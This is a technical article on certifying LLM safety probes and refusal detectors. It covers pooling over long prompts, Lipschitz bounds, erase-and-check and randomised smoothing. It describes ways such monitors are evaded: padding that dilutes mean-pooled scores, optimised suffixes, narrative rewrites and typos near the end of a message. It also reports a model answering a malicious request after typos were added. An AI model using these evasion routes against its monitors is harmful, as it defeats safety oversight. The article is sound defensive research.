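*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest published comparison of pooling rules on long prompts. The researchers built detectors for cyber-attack requests from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the detectors, including the three in the table below, only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The long test prompts combined a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For each detector, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data.

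Two of the detectors in the table are linear and have the same kind of weights, but one pools by the mean and the other by a moving average with α = 0.5. The third is the attention probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments.

| | Linear, mean | Linear, moving average | Selected attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.69% | 11.37% | 8.58% |
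| Long prompts | 99.13% | 1.73% | 3.03% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 63.32% | 5.41% | 26.25% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.95% | 2.41% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives | 47.56% | 14.15% | 42.46% |
| **Benign prompts flagged** | | | |
| Short coding prompts | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions | 11.41% | 16.78% | 6.71% |
| Multi-turn security conversations | 8.20% | 75.41% | 11.48% |
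| Long coding prompts | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% |

The mean-pooled detector missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, as expected from the dilution formula. The moving average reduced the miss rate from 99.13% to 1.73%, so the token scores still contained the signal that the mean had diluted. The same is probably true of most known jailbreaks, since many add text around a request.

In the long prompts, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The guarantee for appended text covers only requests at the start. In the other positions, the request followed hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, which could have changed its activations. The moving-average detector missed few requests overall, so this code rarely hid one from it. Text chosen to hide a request could have a larger effect than ordinary code.

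The moving-average detector also flagged three-quarters of the benign security conversations. All the published rates for this set are multiples of 1/61, which suggests it contains about 61 conversations. Even so, the difference between 75.41% and 8.20% is far too large to be due to chance. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on short prompts, and a higher threshold would have reduced these false alarms but missed more attacks.

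The selected attention probe is a better compromise. It passes each activation through a small neural network, computes attention-weighted averages over windows of 10 tokens, and takes the largest average. Appended text can't lower that maximum either. The probe missed only 3.03% of attacks in long prompts and flagged 11.48% of the benign security conversations. But it missed far more multi-turn and narrative attacks than the moving-average detector did. It is also not linear, so its advantages may come partly from the neural network.

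The windows seem to matter, because an ordinary attention probe, which averages over the whole prompt, missed 87.88% of attacks in long prompts. The probe can learn to give suspicious tokens more weight, but the combined weight of nearly a million other tokens can still dilute their effect. Training it on long prompts lowered the miss rate to 1.34% but was 22 times as expensive.

### Keeping false alarms down

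When a detector uses the maximum token score, a longer prompt has more chances to cross the threshold. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, the detector would wrongly flag about 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts but 59% of 900,000-token prompts. The scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

Averaging scores over a window before taking the maximum reduces false alarms from isolated high scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a 16-token rolling mean in training and a moving average in deployment, which is more convenient there because the system stores only one number between tokens. If one token scores 10 and its neighbours score zero, a 16-token mean rises only to about 0.6. The moving average in Kramár and colleagues' linear detector would rise to 5, so it behaves much more like a plain maximum.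 This may be one reason the detector flagged so many conversations about security.

If a window is too long, the other tokens in it still dilute the score of a harmful phrase. For example, if the phrase's four tokens score +3 each and the other twelve tokens in a 16-token window score −2 each, the average is −0.75, and a detector with a threshold of zero misses the phrase.

Training can also help. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, each label applies to a whole exchange, although the harm may begin partway through. If two exchanges had the same harmless opening and only one turned harmful, an ordinary training loss would push the predicted probability of harm for that opening towards 50%. The system instead uses softmax weights in the loss, so errors on high-scoring tokens count most. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange then has little influence, while the penalty in a harmless exchange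 falls mainly on the tokens most likely to cause a false alarm. On about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, combining this loss with smoothing gave a lower attack success rate than either alone.

The threshold should also be set on prompts as long as those the detector will score in use. Alfano and colleagues set theirs on whole sessions, allowing false alarms in at most 5% of benign ones. They then tested three nonlinear probes on 3,217 benign coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens. The probes flagged only 0.56% to 1.62% of them, even though a single high score was enough to flag a session.

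False alarms matter less when a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

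## When does a margin certify robustness?

Certifying a flagged prompt requires comparing its score with the largest drop in score that any allowed edit can cause. One run of the model gives the score, but finding the largest drop is much harder, and for many kinds of edit it is infeasible.

### The exact condition

Let x be a prompt, h(x) the activation the detector reads, and s(x) = w·h(x) + b the score, with a threshold of zero. Let E be the set of edited versions of x that the certificate should cover. The largest fall is

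D = the largest value of s(x) − s(x′) over all x′ in E

The lowest score among the edited versions is s(x) − D, so the detector flags all of them exactly when

s(x) > D

A proof can use any known upper bound U on D in place of D itself, provided that s(x) > U. If U is much larger than D, the proof fails for many prompts that are robust. For an unflagged prompt, the same argument applies to the largest rise in the score. Dividing both sides of the condition by ‖w‖ expresses it in terms of distance, so that the margin must exceed the furthest that any edit can move the activation in the direction of −w.

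Certification depends on the set E as much as on the margin. If a detector takes the maximum token score, appended text can't lower that score, apart from the template and join exceptions. D is then zero, so a flagged prompt has a certificate even if its margin is tiny.

E should contain only edits that preserve the meaning of the request. Changing one word turns "How do I poison a dog?" into "How do I feed a dog?", which a good detector should not flag. But no formula identifies the edits that preserve meaning, and the two AI judges in the synonym tests of Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita disagreed.

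### From activation distance to edited tokens

A Lipschitz constant links distance in activation space to distance between texts. Choose a distance d(x, x′), such as the number of tokens that differ, and suppose that a constant L satisfies

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for every pair of texts. The change in score is w·(h(x′) − h(x)), because b cancels. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

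|s(x′) − s(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≤ ‖w‖ · L · d(x, x′)

The decision can't change while the right-hand side is below |s(x)|. This gives a radius within which every edited text gets the same decision:

radius = |s(x)| / (L‖w‖) = margin / L

The made-up detector from the first section gave a harmful prompt a score of 10, with ‖w‖ = 5 and a margin of 2. If L is 0.8 per replaced token, the radius is 2.5, so replacing one or two tokens can't remove the flag. If L is 5, the radius is 0.4, and the proof doesn't cover even one replacement.

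The margin alone gives no information about L. A developer could multiply every activation by 10 before the detector reads it and divide w by 10. All the scores and decisions would stay the same, but ‖w‖ would shrink to a tenth and every margin would be ten times larger. L would also be ten times larger, so the radius in edited tokens would not change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on this kind of certificate, makes the same point about networks in general: a large margin is no evidence of robustness unless L is known and small.

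Some published certificates cover changes to activations but not to text. *WARP* (2026) describes a way to correct a text classifier's mistakes by changing the weights of an inner layer. The method guarantees each corrected example a stable region of radius γ/(2L), where γ is a minimum margin that the correction enforces. Here L covers only the changed layer and the classifier after it, so the region is a ball around the example's internal representation. The proof doesn't establish which edited texts fall inside that ball.

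### Sensitivity differs between prompts

A single L has to cover the most sensitive prompt there is, while many prompts may be far less sensitive. Here are two flagged prompts, with ‖w‖ = 1:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 8 | 3 |
| Largest loss per edited token | 4 | 0.5 |
| Edits needed to reach the boundary | 2 | 6 |
| Edits covered, using the prompt's own sensitivity | 1 | 5 |
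| Edits covered, using L = 4 for both | 1 | 0 |

Prompt A has the larger margin, but two edits can remove its flag, while prompt B stays flagged after any five edits. With L = 4 for both prompts, the certificates are valid but wrongly rank A as more robust than B. Using each prompt's own sensitivity corrects the ranking, but that sensitivity bound must hold for every edited version within the radius, because even one edit could make prompt B more sensitive.

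Ranking prompts by margin works only if margin and true robustness rise together. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call this property margin consistency and prove that it is necessary and sufficient for separating fragile inputs from robust ones with a cutoff on the margin. Prompts A and B show why it is necessary. Against three edits, A is fragile with a margin of 8 and B is robust with a margin of 3, so any cutoff that classes A as fragile also misclassifies B.

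A Lipschitz constant does not imply margin consistency, because it limits how fast scores can change but still lets the rate vary between inputs. Ngnawé and colleagues tested image classifiers trained to resist small changes and found strong correlations, up to 0.86, in most of them and weaker correlations in two. For suffixes added to language model prompts, Ball and colleagues found that the starting projection was only one of several factors correlated with resistance.

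### How typos move an activation

A typing error can change activations much more at some positions in a prompt than at others. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) changed single tokens by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. In three models, the activation at the changed token rotated by 43° to 56° on average, while its length stayed about the same. The effect on later tokens fell to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

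If an activation of length R rotates by an angle θ and keeps its length, it moves a distance of 2R sin(θ/2). The score can't change by more than ‖w‖ times that distance. The table applies this formula to the average rotations at the last token of the user's message, in the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Edit | Tokens from the edit to the reading position | Average rotation | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
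| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 0.06R |
| Neighbouring-key typo | 10 | 4.7° | 0.08R |
| Question mark to full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 0.14R |
| Question mark to slash | 1 | 26.4° | 0.46R |
| A different prompt altogether | – | 34.6° | 0.59R |

In Huang and colleagues' tests, a typical harmful prompt had a margin of about 0.35R. This exceeds the distances for the first three edits but not for the slash. It does not certify robustness even to those three edits, because the table gives average rotations and a proof requires the largest rotation.

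David and colleagues then added a few common typing errors near the end of each message, changing an average of 3.3 characters. At a 1% false positive rate, a linear probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. When they instead put typos in every second word, which takes many more edits, the same probe's detection rate fell by only 6.9 percentage points. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of distance for a detector that reads one token, because the location of the edits can matter more.

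Other detectors were vulnerable to different edits. A probe that averaged the last 16 tokens lost 0.9 points from the errors near the end and 4.5 from the typos throughout. A nonlinear probe that averaged over the whole message lost 0.3 points from the errors near the end and 16.8 from the typos throughout. The ranking of the detectors therefore depends on which edits the test includes, just as a certificate depends on E.

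The researchers also tried to lower the sensitivity directly by adding a short fixed text after the user's message and reading the activation there, a few tokens past the errors. This reduced the linear probe's loss from 12.0 points to 0.6, while training the probe on text with errors reduced it only to 3.7.

### Multiplying the layers' bounds

The simplest way to bound L for a whole model is to bound each layer and multiply. If one layer can stretch a difference by a factor of at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together can stretch it by at most L₁L₂. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to its input. If the added part has a constant of 0.5, the layer as a whole has a bound of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Over 32 layers the bound becomes

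1.5³² ≈ 430,000

If replacing one token changes the model's input by a distance of 1, this bound certifies the replacement only for a margin above 430,000.

Real differences usually grow much less, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran the same texts through models in batches of different sizes, which changes how the hardware rounds its calculations. Relative to the activation's length, the resulting differences typically grew by a factor of 1.01 per layer, or about 1.4 over 32 layers. But this is the typical growth of rounding errors, and a proof has to cover the worst growth of any difference an edit can cause.

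Keeping the weights small during training can lower the bound, but it can also greatly reduce accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers with 145 million parameters trained in this way. A model with a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Relaxing the limits enough to match the baseline's accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴, yet the largest activation in that model, over a batch of 393,000 tokens, was only 160. A bound can therefore be correct and still have almost no relation to what the model does on real text.

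Better mathematics could close some of this gap, but probably not all of it. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for simple feedforward networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Brau and colleagues add that a tighter estimate of L does not by itself produce large certificates, because ordinary training does not push the boundary away from the inputs. As far as they know, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those for convolutional models, which apply small learned filters along their input.

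Multiplication does give usable certificates for some small text classifiers. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, measure the distance between texts by the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. The usual distances between vectors don't work here, because an insertion changes the length of the text. Between layers, they use a distance that pairs up the vectors of the two sequences and adds the full length of any vector left without a partner. They then multiply the layers' constants and get

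certified edits = margin / L, rounded down

where the margin is the gap between the scores of two classes and L is the constant for that gap. They trained convolutional classifiers to have L = 1. On a set of news articles, 38.80% of the test texts were both correctly classified and certified against any single-character edit. For two edits the figure was 13.93%. These classifiers are far smaller and simpler than a chat model, and the certified share still falls by almost two-thirds with the second edit.

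### Attention and bounded inputs

Attention causes a further problem, since its sensitivity has no upper limit if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves this. In a small example, each token is a single number, and one token attends to itself and two others. The attention weight on each token is proportional to e raised to the product of its number and the attending token's number, and the output is the weighted average of the three numbers.

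Suppose the first token is 0 and the others are R and −R. All three products are 0, so the weights are equal and the output is 0. Now change the first token to a small number ε. The weight on R rises slightly, the weight on −R falls slightly, and the output becomes approximately

ε/3 + (2/3)R²ε

Attention multiplies the change by about 67 when R = 10 and by about 6,667 when R = 100, so no single constant bounds this factor for every R.

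However, a language model's vocabulary and prompt length are finite, so its input vectors cannot be arbitrarily large. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that attention does have a Lipschitz constant on such a bounded set. Normalisation layers also help, because they rescale each vector before attention uses it. But layer normalisation divides by the spread of the numbers in a vector, so it can greatly amplify a change when those numbers are nearly equal.

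Bounding the inputs makes L finite but not necessarily small. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes bounds for attention that grow with input size and sequence length. For inputs of bounded size, Castin and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of one attention layer is at most C√n, where n is the number of tokens and C depends on the weights and on how large the inputs can be. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, they measured slower growth, at about n^(1/4). Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 would multiply C√n by 10 and n^(1/4) by about 3.2.

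They also constructed inputs on which the sensitivity grew like √n, so the bound can't be tightened much for arbitrary vectors. But they fed those vectors directly into the attention layer, and there may be no text that produces them. A bound restricted to real prompts could be lower, if someone could describe the activations that real prompts produce.

### Estimates from samples

A developer could instead try many edits, measure how far each one moves the activation, and take the largest movement per edited token as an estimate of L. The true L is at least this large and may be much larger. If the estimate is too low, the radius will be too large, and the guarantee may cover edits that change the detector's decision.

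For example, suppose ‖w‖ = 1, a prompt has a margin of 3, and the worst of 1,000 sampled replacements lowers its score by 0.4. The estimated radius is 3/0.4 = 7.5 edits. But if one untested replacement lowers the score by 3.5, a single edit removes the flag. Estimates from the gradient can also overestimate the radius, since the gradient describes only very small changes around one input.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, show how much test results and proofs can differ. They call numerical bounds for standard pretrained networks vacuous and use local estimates instead. Their detectors for image classifiers rely on the fact that a small change can't move an image far past the boundary, so a successfully altered image must have a small margin. How small it must be depends on the Lipschitz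 constant L.

With one standard image classifier, the detectors rejected every successful attack of the permitted size in the tests. But the estimate of L was large enough for a proof in only 62% to 82% of those cases. A more cautious estimate raised the proven share by up to 34.8 percentage points and also led to more false alarms and more computation. Readers could easily mistake the perfect test result for a guarantee if the proven cases were not counted separately.

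### Checking every edit

If the set of edits is small enough, a developer can run the model on every edited version of the prompt instead of using L. The lowest score then shows exactly whether any of those edits changes the detector's decision. The table gives the number of versions for a prompt of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000.

| Edits allowed | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Replace any one token | 3.8 million |
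| Replace any two tokens | 7 trillion |
| Keep each token or swap it for one of 10 synonyms, in any combination | 1.7 × 10³¹ |
| Append any 20 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁰² |

At 1,000 versions a second, the first row takes 64 minutes and the second more than 200 years. A developer might accept an hour's wait to study one important prompt, but not to screen live traffic. Reusing stored computation for the tokens before each edit would roughly halve the time for the first row but make no practical difference to the last two.

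The check in the first row covers every one-token replacement but not every one-word replacement, because replacing one word may change several tokens. Many of the 3.8 million versions also turn the request into a harmless one, so a good detector will often fail the check. The developer then has to decide which of the unflagged versions still make the original request.

A list of approved synonyms avoids that problem. With ten synonyms for each token and only one replacement at a time, there are 300 versions to check. Checking them all can provide a certificate, but it doesn't cover two replacements at once or any synonym missing from the list.

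No one can check all suffixes of 20 tokens this way. A certificate for suffixes has to come from the structure of the detector, as it does with maximum pooling, or from a bound on L.

### Why surviving random noise proves little

Adding random noise to an activation and checking whether the decision changes takes little compute, but it rarely finds the directions in which a small displacement would change the decision. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, a random displacement of length 10 typically moved the activation by about 0.16 along w. If the margin is 1, fewer than one in ten billion such displacements will cross the boundary, although a displacement a tenth as long is enough if it points directly against w.

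*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) compares robustness to adversarial changes with robustness to random noise. It defines adversarial robustness as the length of the shortest displacement that changes the decision, averaged over inputs. Robustness to random noise is the largest length at which a random displacement changes the decision with no more than a chosen small probability. For linear classifiers, robustness to random noise is larger than adversarial robustness by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 4,096, √d is 64.

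Random noise makes a detector look too robust, because edits to text don't move activations at random. In the earlier word-pair experiment, harm-related words moved activations much further along a shared direction than random displacements of the same length would. The worst displacement in activation space may make the detector look too fragile, because there may be no text that moves an activation straight against w by exactly the margin.

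Khatri's experiments show that a detector can be almost unaffected by numerical noise and still be sensitive to a change in wording, though the probes classified sentiment and spam, not refusal. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size typically moved activations by about 1% of their length. Across all the settings Khatri tested, 0.076% of the probes' decisions at the last prompt token changed. When rounding differences led a model to generate different words, 12.9% of decisions on the generated text changed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% when the words stayed the same.

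### How far linear approximations hold

The score is linear in the activation the detector reads, but the layers that compute that activation from text are not linear. If they were, the gradient would give both L and the worst edit. Researchers often use the gradient as an approximation anyway, and the error can be large.

The standard bound on this error appears in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), which uses it for the log-odds that a model shows some behaviour. If h₀ is the point where one measures the gradient, and the function's curvature is never more than K nearby, then

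error ≤ (K/2) · ‖h − h₀‖²

Doubling the distance doubles the linear effect but quadruples the possible error. With a slope of 1 and K = 0.1, the error is at most 5% of the linear effect at a distance of 1, but it can equal the linear effect at a distance of 20. Replacing a token is not a small step, and nobody has a useful value of K for a large model's layers.

Measurements inside language models seem to conflict on how well gradients predict the effect of an intervention. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) used gradients to predict how replacing parts of an activation would change a Llama model's output. Across 200 samples and seven layers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the actual changes, and the errors were largest in the earliest layer tested. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a post on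 LessWrong, reports that gradient-based estimates captured only 23% to 47% of an intervention's actual effect in three model families.

Both results can be true, because correlation ignores scale. If every prediction were a third of the actual change, the correlation would be perfect. Researchers can use well-correlated predictions to find the most influential parts of an activation, but a certificate depends on the size of the largest change. An estimate that is a third of the actual fall would make the radius three times too large.

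The LessWrong post also tested how far one can push an activation along a direction before the effect stops being proportional to the push. It used eight models with 120 inputs each. At the usual steering strength, the effect was not proportional on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method. The experiment measured the effect on the model's prediction loss, so the result applies to the layers after the push rather than to a detector's score at the point of the push.

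Large pushes can also have little effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer of six models and measured how much the activations near the last layer changed. Small rotations had little effect, a pattern known as an activation plateau. Rotations towards concepts such as gender or wealth had more effect than rotations in random directions.

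Concept directions also had more effect than mixtures of two of them, which the researchers take as evidence that the models correct errors while preserving meaningful features. For two equally sensitive directions, their fitted curve implies that a perturbation along an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger to have the same effect. Sensitivity varied much more between individual directions, by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure, so a test that uses only a few directions could easily miss the most sensitive one.

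Gradient estimates are especially risky for certification on plateaus, where the score barely changes. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed one prompt's activation into another's after the first layer. The model's output hardly changed within a region, then changed sharply at the region's edge. The edges were sharper in larger models and after more training. If a detector's score follows the same pattern, a prompt with a score of 3 might have a slope of only 0.01 per unit of distance. Dividing the score by the slope would put the boundary 300 units away, but the score could turn negative at the region's edge, which might be only 2 units away.

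### The detector's decision and the model's behaviour

A certificate guarantees that a detector's decision is stable, but the decision may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues stress this for classifiers in general. If a detector misses a harmful prompt by a wide margin, a valid certificate would show that it also misses every nearby version. Developers should report the share of harmful prompts that are both flagged and certified, because the certified share alone could include such misses.

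The detector's decision and the model's answer can also change separately. David and colleagues looked closely at a few examples from the typo experiments. When a message had a few errors near the end, the probe failed but the model's response stayed essentially the same. With typos in every second word, the model answered a malicious request that it had refused without the typos.

Certifying the answer itself would be harder still. A detector makes one decision from one number, while a model generates an answer as a long series of tokens, each of which affects the next. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing only the batch size made the outputs diverge by the 20th generated token in 25% of cases. A certificate for the model's behaviour would have to cover all of these possible answers and include a definition of which ones are harmful.

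A system can avoid this problem by returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fires. A certificate that the detector flags every edited version in E then also guarantees that the user gets no harmful answer to any of them. If the system steers the model instead, the certificate guarantees only that the steering switches on.

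## Which guarantees can be had by other means?

A developer can certify a detector without bounding how far an edit moves an activation. The main alternatives run the detector on many altered copies of a prompt and combine the decisions. They need only the decision on each copy, so they work with any detector, including a linear one. Some of these guarantees hold for every edit in a stated set, while others hold only for most edits.

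### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check protects a detector against text added to the end of a prompt. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, begin by choosing d, the longest addition the guarantee should cover. The procedure is then:

1. Run the detector on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run it again, then the last two tokens, and so on up to the last d.
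3. Flag the prompt if the detector flags any of these d + 1 versions.

Suppose the detector flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker appends at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is then P itself, so the procedure flags the longer prompt, whatever the attacker appended.

The certified detection rate is the share of harmful prompts that the procedure is guaranteed to flag, no matter which suffix of up to d tokens is added. By this argument, it equals the detector's ordinary detection rate on harmful prompts without a suffix. A developer can therefore measure it without generating attacks, and it does not fall as d grows. Kumar and colleagues tested two detectors on AdvBench. Llama 2, prompted to act as a classifier, had a rate of 92% on 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test prompts. Without erase-and-check,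 optimised suffixes of only 12 tokens cut DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

The cost is more false alarms, because a harmless prompt has to pass every check. With d = 20 there are 21 checks. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 0.19

The versions overlap, so their errors are not independent, and the total false positive rate could be anywhere from 1% to 21%. If the checks were independent, keeping the total at 1% would require a rate of about 0.05% per check. The developer would have to raise the threshold, which would also lower the certified detection rate.

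Shortening a safe prompt can also make it seem more harmful, as when "process" is cut from the earlier question about killing a child process. Kumar and colleagues addressed this by adding shortened safe prompts to DistilBERT's training data. For suffixes of up to 30 tokens, erase-and-check still passed more than 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and more than 98% with DistilBERT. But the test was easy because ChatGPT had written the safe prompts on topics such as solar energy and Marie Curie, and they averaged only about 15 tokens, so a typical one had no tokens left well before the twentieth removal.

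### Erase-and-check with a linear detector

Kumar and colleagues ran their detectors separately on each version, but a linear detector can often get every score from one run. Later tokens don't affect earlier activations, so if the detector reads the last token of the user's message, the score after removing i tokens is the score that token T − i already had in the full prompt. Erase-and-check then flags the prompt when

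max(s_T, s_{T−1}, …, s_{T−d}) > threshold

This is maximum pooling over the last d + 1 tokens. Pooling over all the tokens instead removes the limit on the suffix's length but causes more false alarms.

A mean-pooled detector can use the same shortcut by averaging the scores up to each token and taking the largest average. In the earlier dilution example, the average at the end of the request is 3, and no later text can change it.

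A detector that reads a template token needs slightly more computation, because the system has to recompute the template after each shortened version of the message. With a five-token template and d = 20, the system recomputes about 105 template tokens. The guarantee then covers text appended to the user's message, which maximum pooling over the template tokens does not cover. The small exception for characters that merge where the added text begins still applies.

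### Added text in other places

Kumar and colleagues extend the method to text inserted anywhere in the prompt by removing each possible block of up to d tokens in turn. This produces about nd versions of a prompt of n tokens, or 3,000 for n = 100 and d = 30. A persona template that surrounds a request adds two blocks, one before it and one after. Covering both takes on the order of (nd)² versions, or millions for the same prompt.

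If the added tokens can be scattered through the prompt, the procedure has to try removing every subset of tokens up to the size limit. A 30-token prompt has 768,212 versions with up to six tokens removed. With DistilBERT, checking a safe prompt took an average of 0.32 seconds for up to two removed tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. The shortcut for linear detectors doesn't work here, because removing a token from the middle changes the activations of all later tokens.

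Checking only some versions is faster but loses the certificate. When Kumar and colleagues checked a random 30% of the shortened versions, they still caught more than 90% of prompts with optimised suffixes. The random sample would often have missed the exact original prompt, so removing most of a suffix, or slightly too much, must usually have been enough to catch the prompt.

None of these versions covers rewording, since removing tokens can't restore the words that an attacker replaced.

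### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can provide a guarantee against replaced tokens. The technique comes from image classification, where a system classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common label. For text, the system can keep k of the prompt's N tokens at random, hide the rest and run the detector on what remains. It repeats this many times and returns the most common decision.

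Let p_A be the probability that a random sample gets the most common decision, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Suppose an attacker replaces r of the N tokens. If a sample happens to leave out all r of them, the detector sees exactly what it would have seen in the original prompt. The probability of this is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The attacker can affect only the other samples, which have a total probability of 1 − ρ. At worst, all of them switch from decision A to decision B. The original decision still wins if

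p_A − (1 − ρ) > p_B + (1 − ρ)

which rearranges to

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ)

A detector has only two decisions, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the condition becomes p_A > 1.5 − ρ. No vote can satisfy it unless ρ is above 0.5, so more than half of the samples must avoid every changed token. The table shows what this requires for a prompt of 100 tokens.

| Tokens kept | Tokens changed | ρ | Required p_A |
|---|---|---|---|
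| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | Above 0.60 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.52 | Above 0.98 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.10 | Impossible |
| 3 | 1 | 0.97 | Above 0.53 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.51 | Above 0.99 |

Keeping three random tokens from a 100-token prompt makes a certificate for 20 changes possible in theory. But three tokens will rarely show that the request is harmful, so a detector is very unlikely to flag 99% of the samples.

The system also has to estimate p_A from samples. To show with 99.9% confidence that p_A meets the condition in the last row, it would need about 850 samples, and the detector would have to flag every one. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike the one from erase-and-check.

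A refusal detector doesn't have to use a majority vote. If the system flags a prompt whenever more than a share τ of its samples look harmful, a flagged prompt stays flagged as long as

share of samples flagged > τ + (1 − ρ)

With τ = 0.1, ten tokens kept and six changed, the detector needs to flag 58% of the samples instead of 98%. But the system will then refuse a harmless prompt whenever the detector flags more than a tenth of its samples. Erase-and-check goes further and refuses a prompt if even one of its shortened versions is flagged. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same versions could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens.

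A hidden token's own activation still depends on its word, so a linear detector must leave hidden tokens out of its pooling as well as stop other tokens from attending to them. Hiding tokens also changes the activations of later ones, so each sample requires a separate run of the model.

### A published certificate that does not hold

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of smoothing to Llama 3 8B. They hide a random part of the user's text, leave the system prompt and template intact, and fine-tune the model to judge requests from what remains.

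Their proof ends with the condition derived above, but their theorem and algorithm use a different one:

p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ

The right-hand side is too small by exactly 1. If a prompt has 100 tokens, each sample keeps ten, and an attacker changes 20, this inequality certifies any vote with p_A above about 0.90. But 90% of the samples contain a changed token, and the attacker might be able to flip all of them.

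The error matters because it affects nearly all the settings they tested. The table compares their median certified radius, in changed tokens, with the largest radius the correct condition allows for a prompt of any length, even if every sample gives the same decision. They used MMLU, a general knowledge test, to measure how much hiding tokens harms ordinary answers.

| Share of tokens kept | MMLU accuracy | Reported median radius | Largest radius possible |
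|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 40% | 62.4% | 18 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |

The setting they recommend keeps 70% of the tokens, so one changed token appears in 70% of the samples, which is enough to reverse any vote. Even under their printed inequality, 100,000 samples that all agree would certify at most 7 changed tokens at this setting, but they report a median radius of 8 in one experiment and an average of 14.6 in another.

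The measured results don't depend on the inequality. At the same setting, attack success with optimised suffixes fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. This is evidence that the defence worked against the attacks tested, but there is no valid proof of the certified accuracy of 73.5% for five changed tokens.

Cheng and colleagues also overstate which edits their certificate covers. They include insertions and deletions, but their proof compares the two prompts position by position. Inserting or deleting a token shifts every token after it, so the proof works only for substitutions.

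### Synonyms and padding

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, use synonyms instead of hiding words. Their method first asks a language model to shorten the text to its most important words. It then replaces random words with synonyms, discards samples whose meaning is too different from the main group, and takes a vote. The certificate covers a number of word substitutions, and the condition is

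p_A − p_B > 2γ(1 − ρ)

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, represents how reliably the replacements preserve meaning. Setting γ = 1 gives the standard condition, and a smaller γ gives larger radii.

On GPT-3.5, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for sentiment in short reviews, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for mathematical word problems. Hiding words without replacing them gave averages of 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. The tasks and certificates did not concern refusal, but even a favourable version of this approach covers changes to only a few words.

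These radii also depend on assumptions that an attacker might break. If an attacker changes a word, its synonyms change too, so a sample that replaces the word may still reflect the edit. The standard proof assumes that such samples are the same with or without the edit. The certificate counts changes to the shortened text, whereas an attacker edits the full text and could affect which words the language model keeps.

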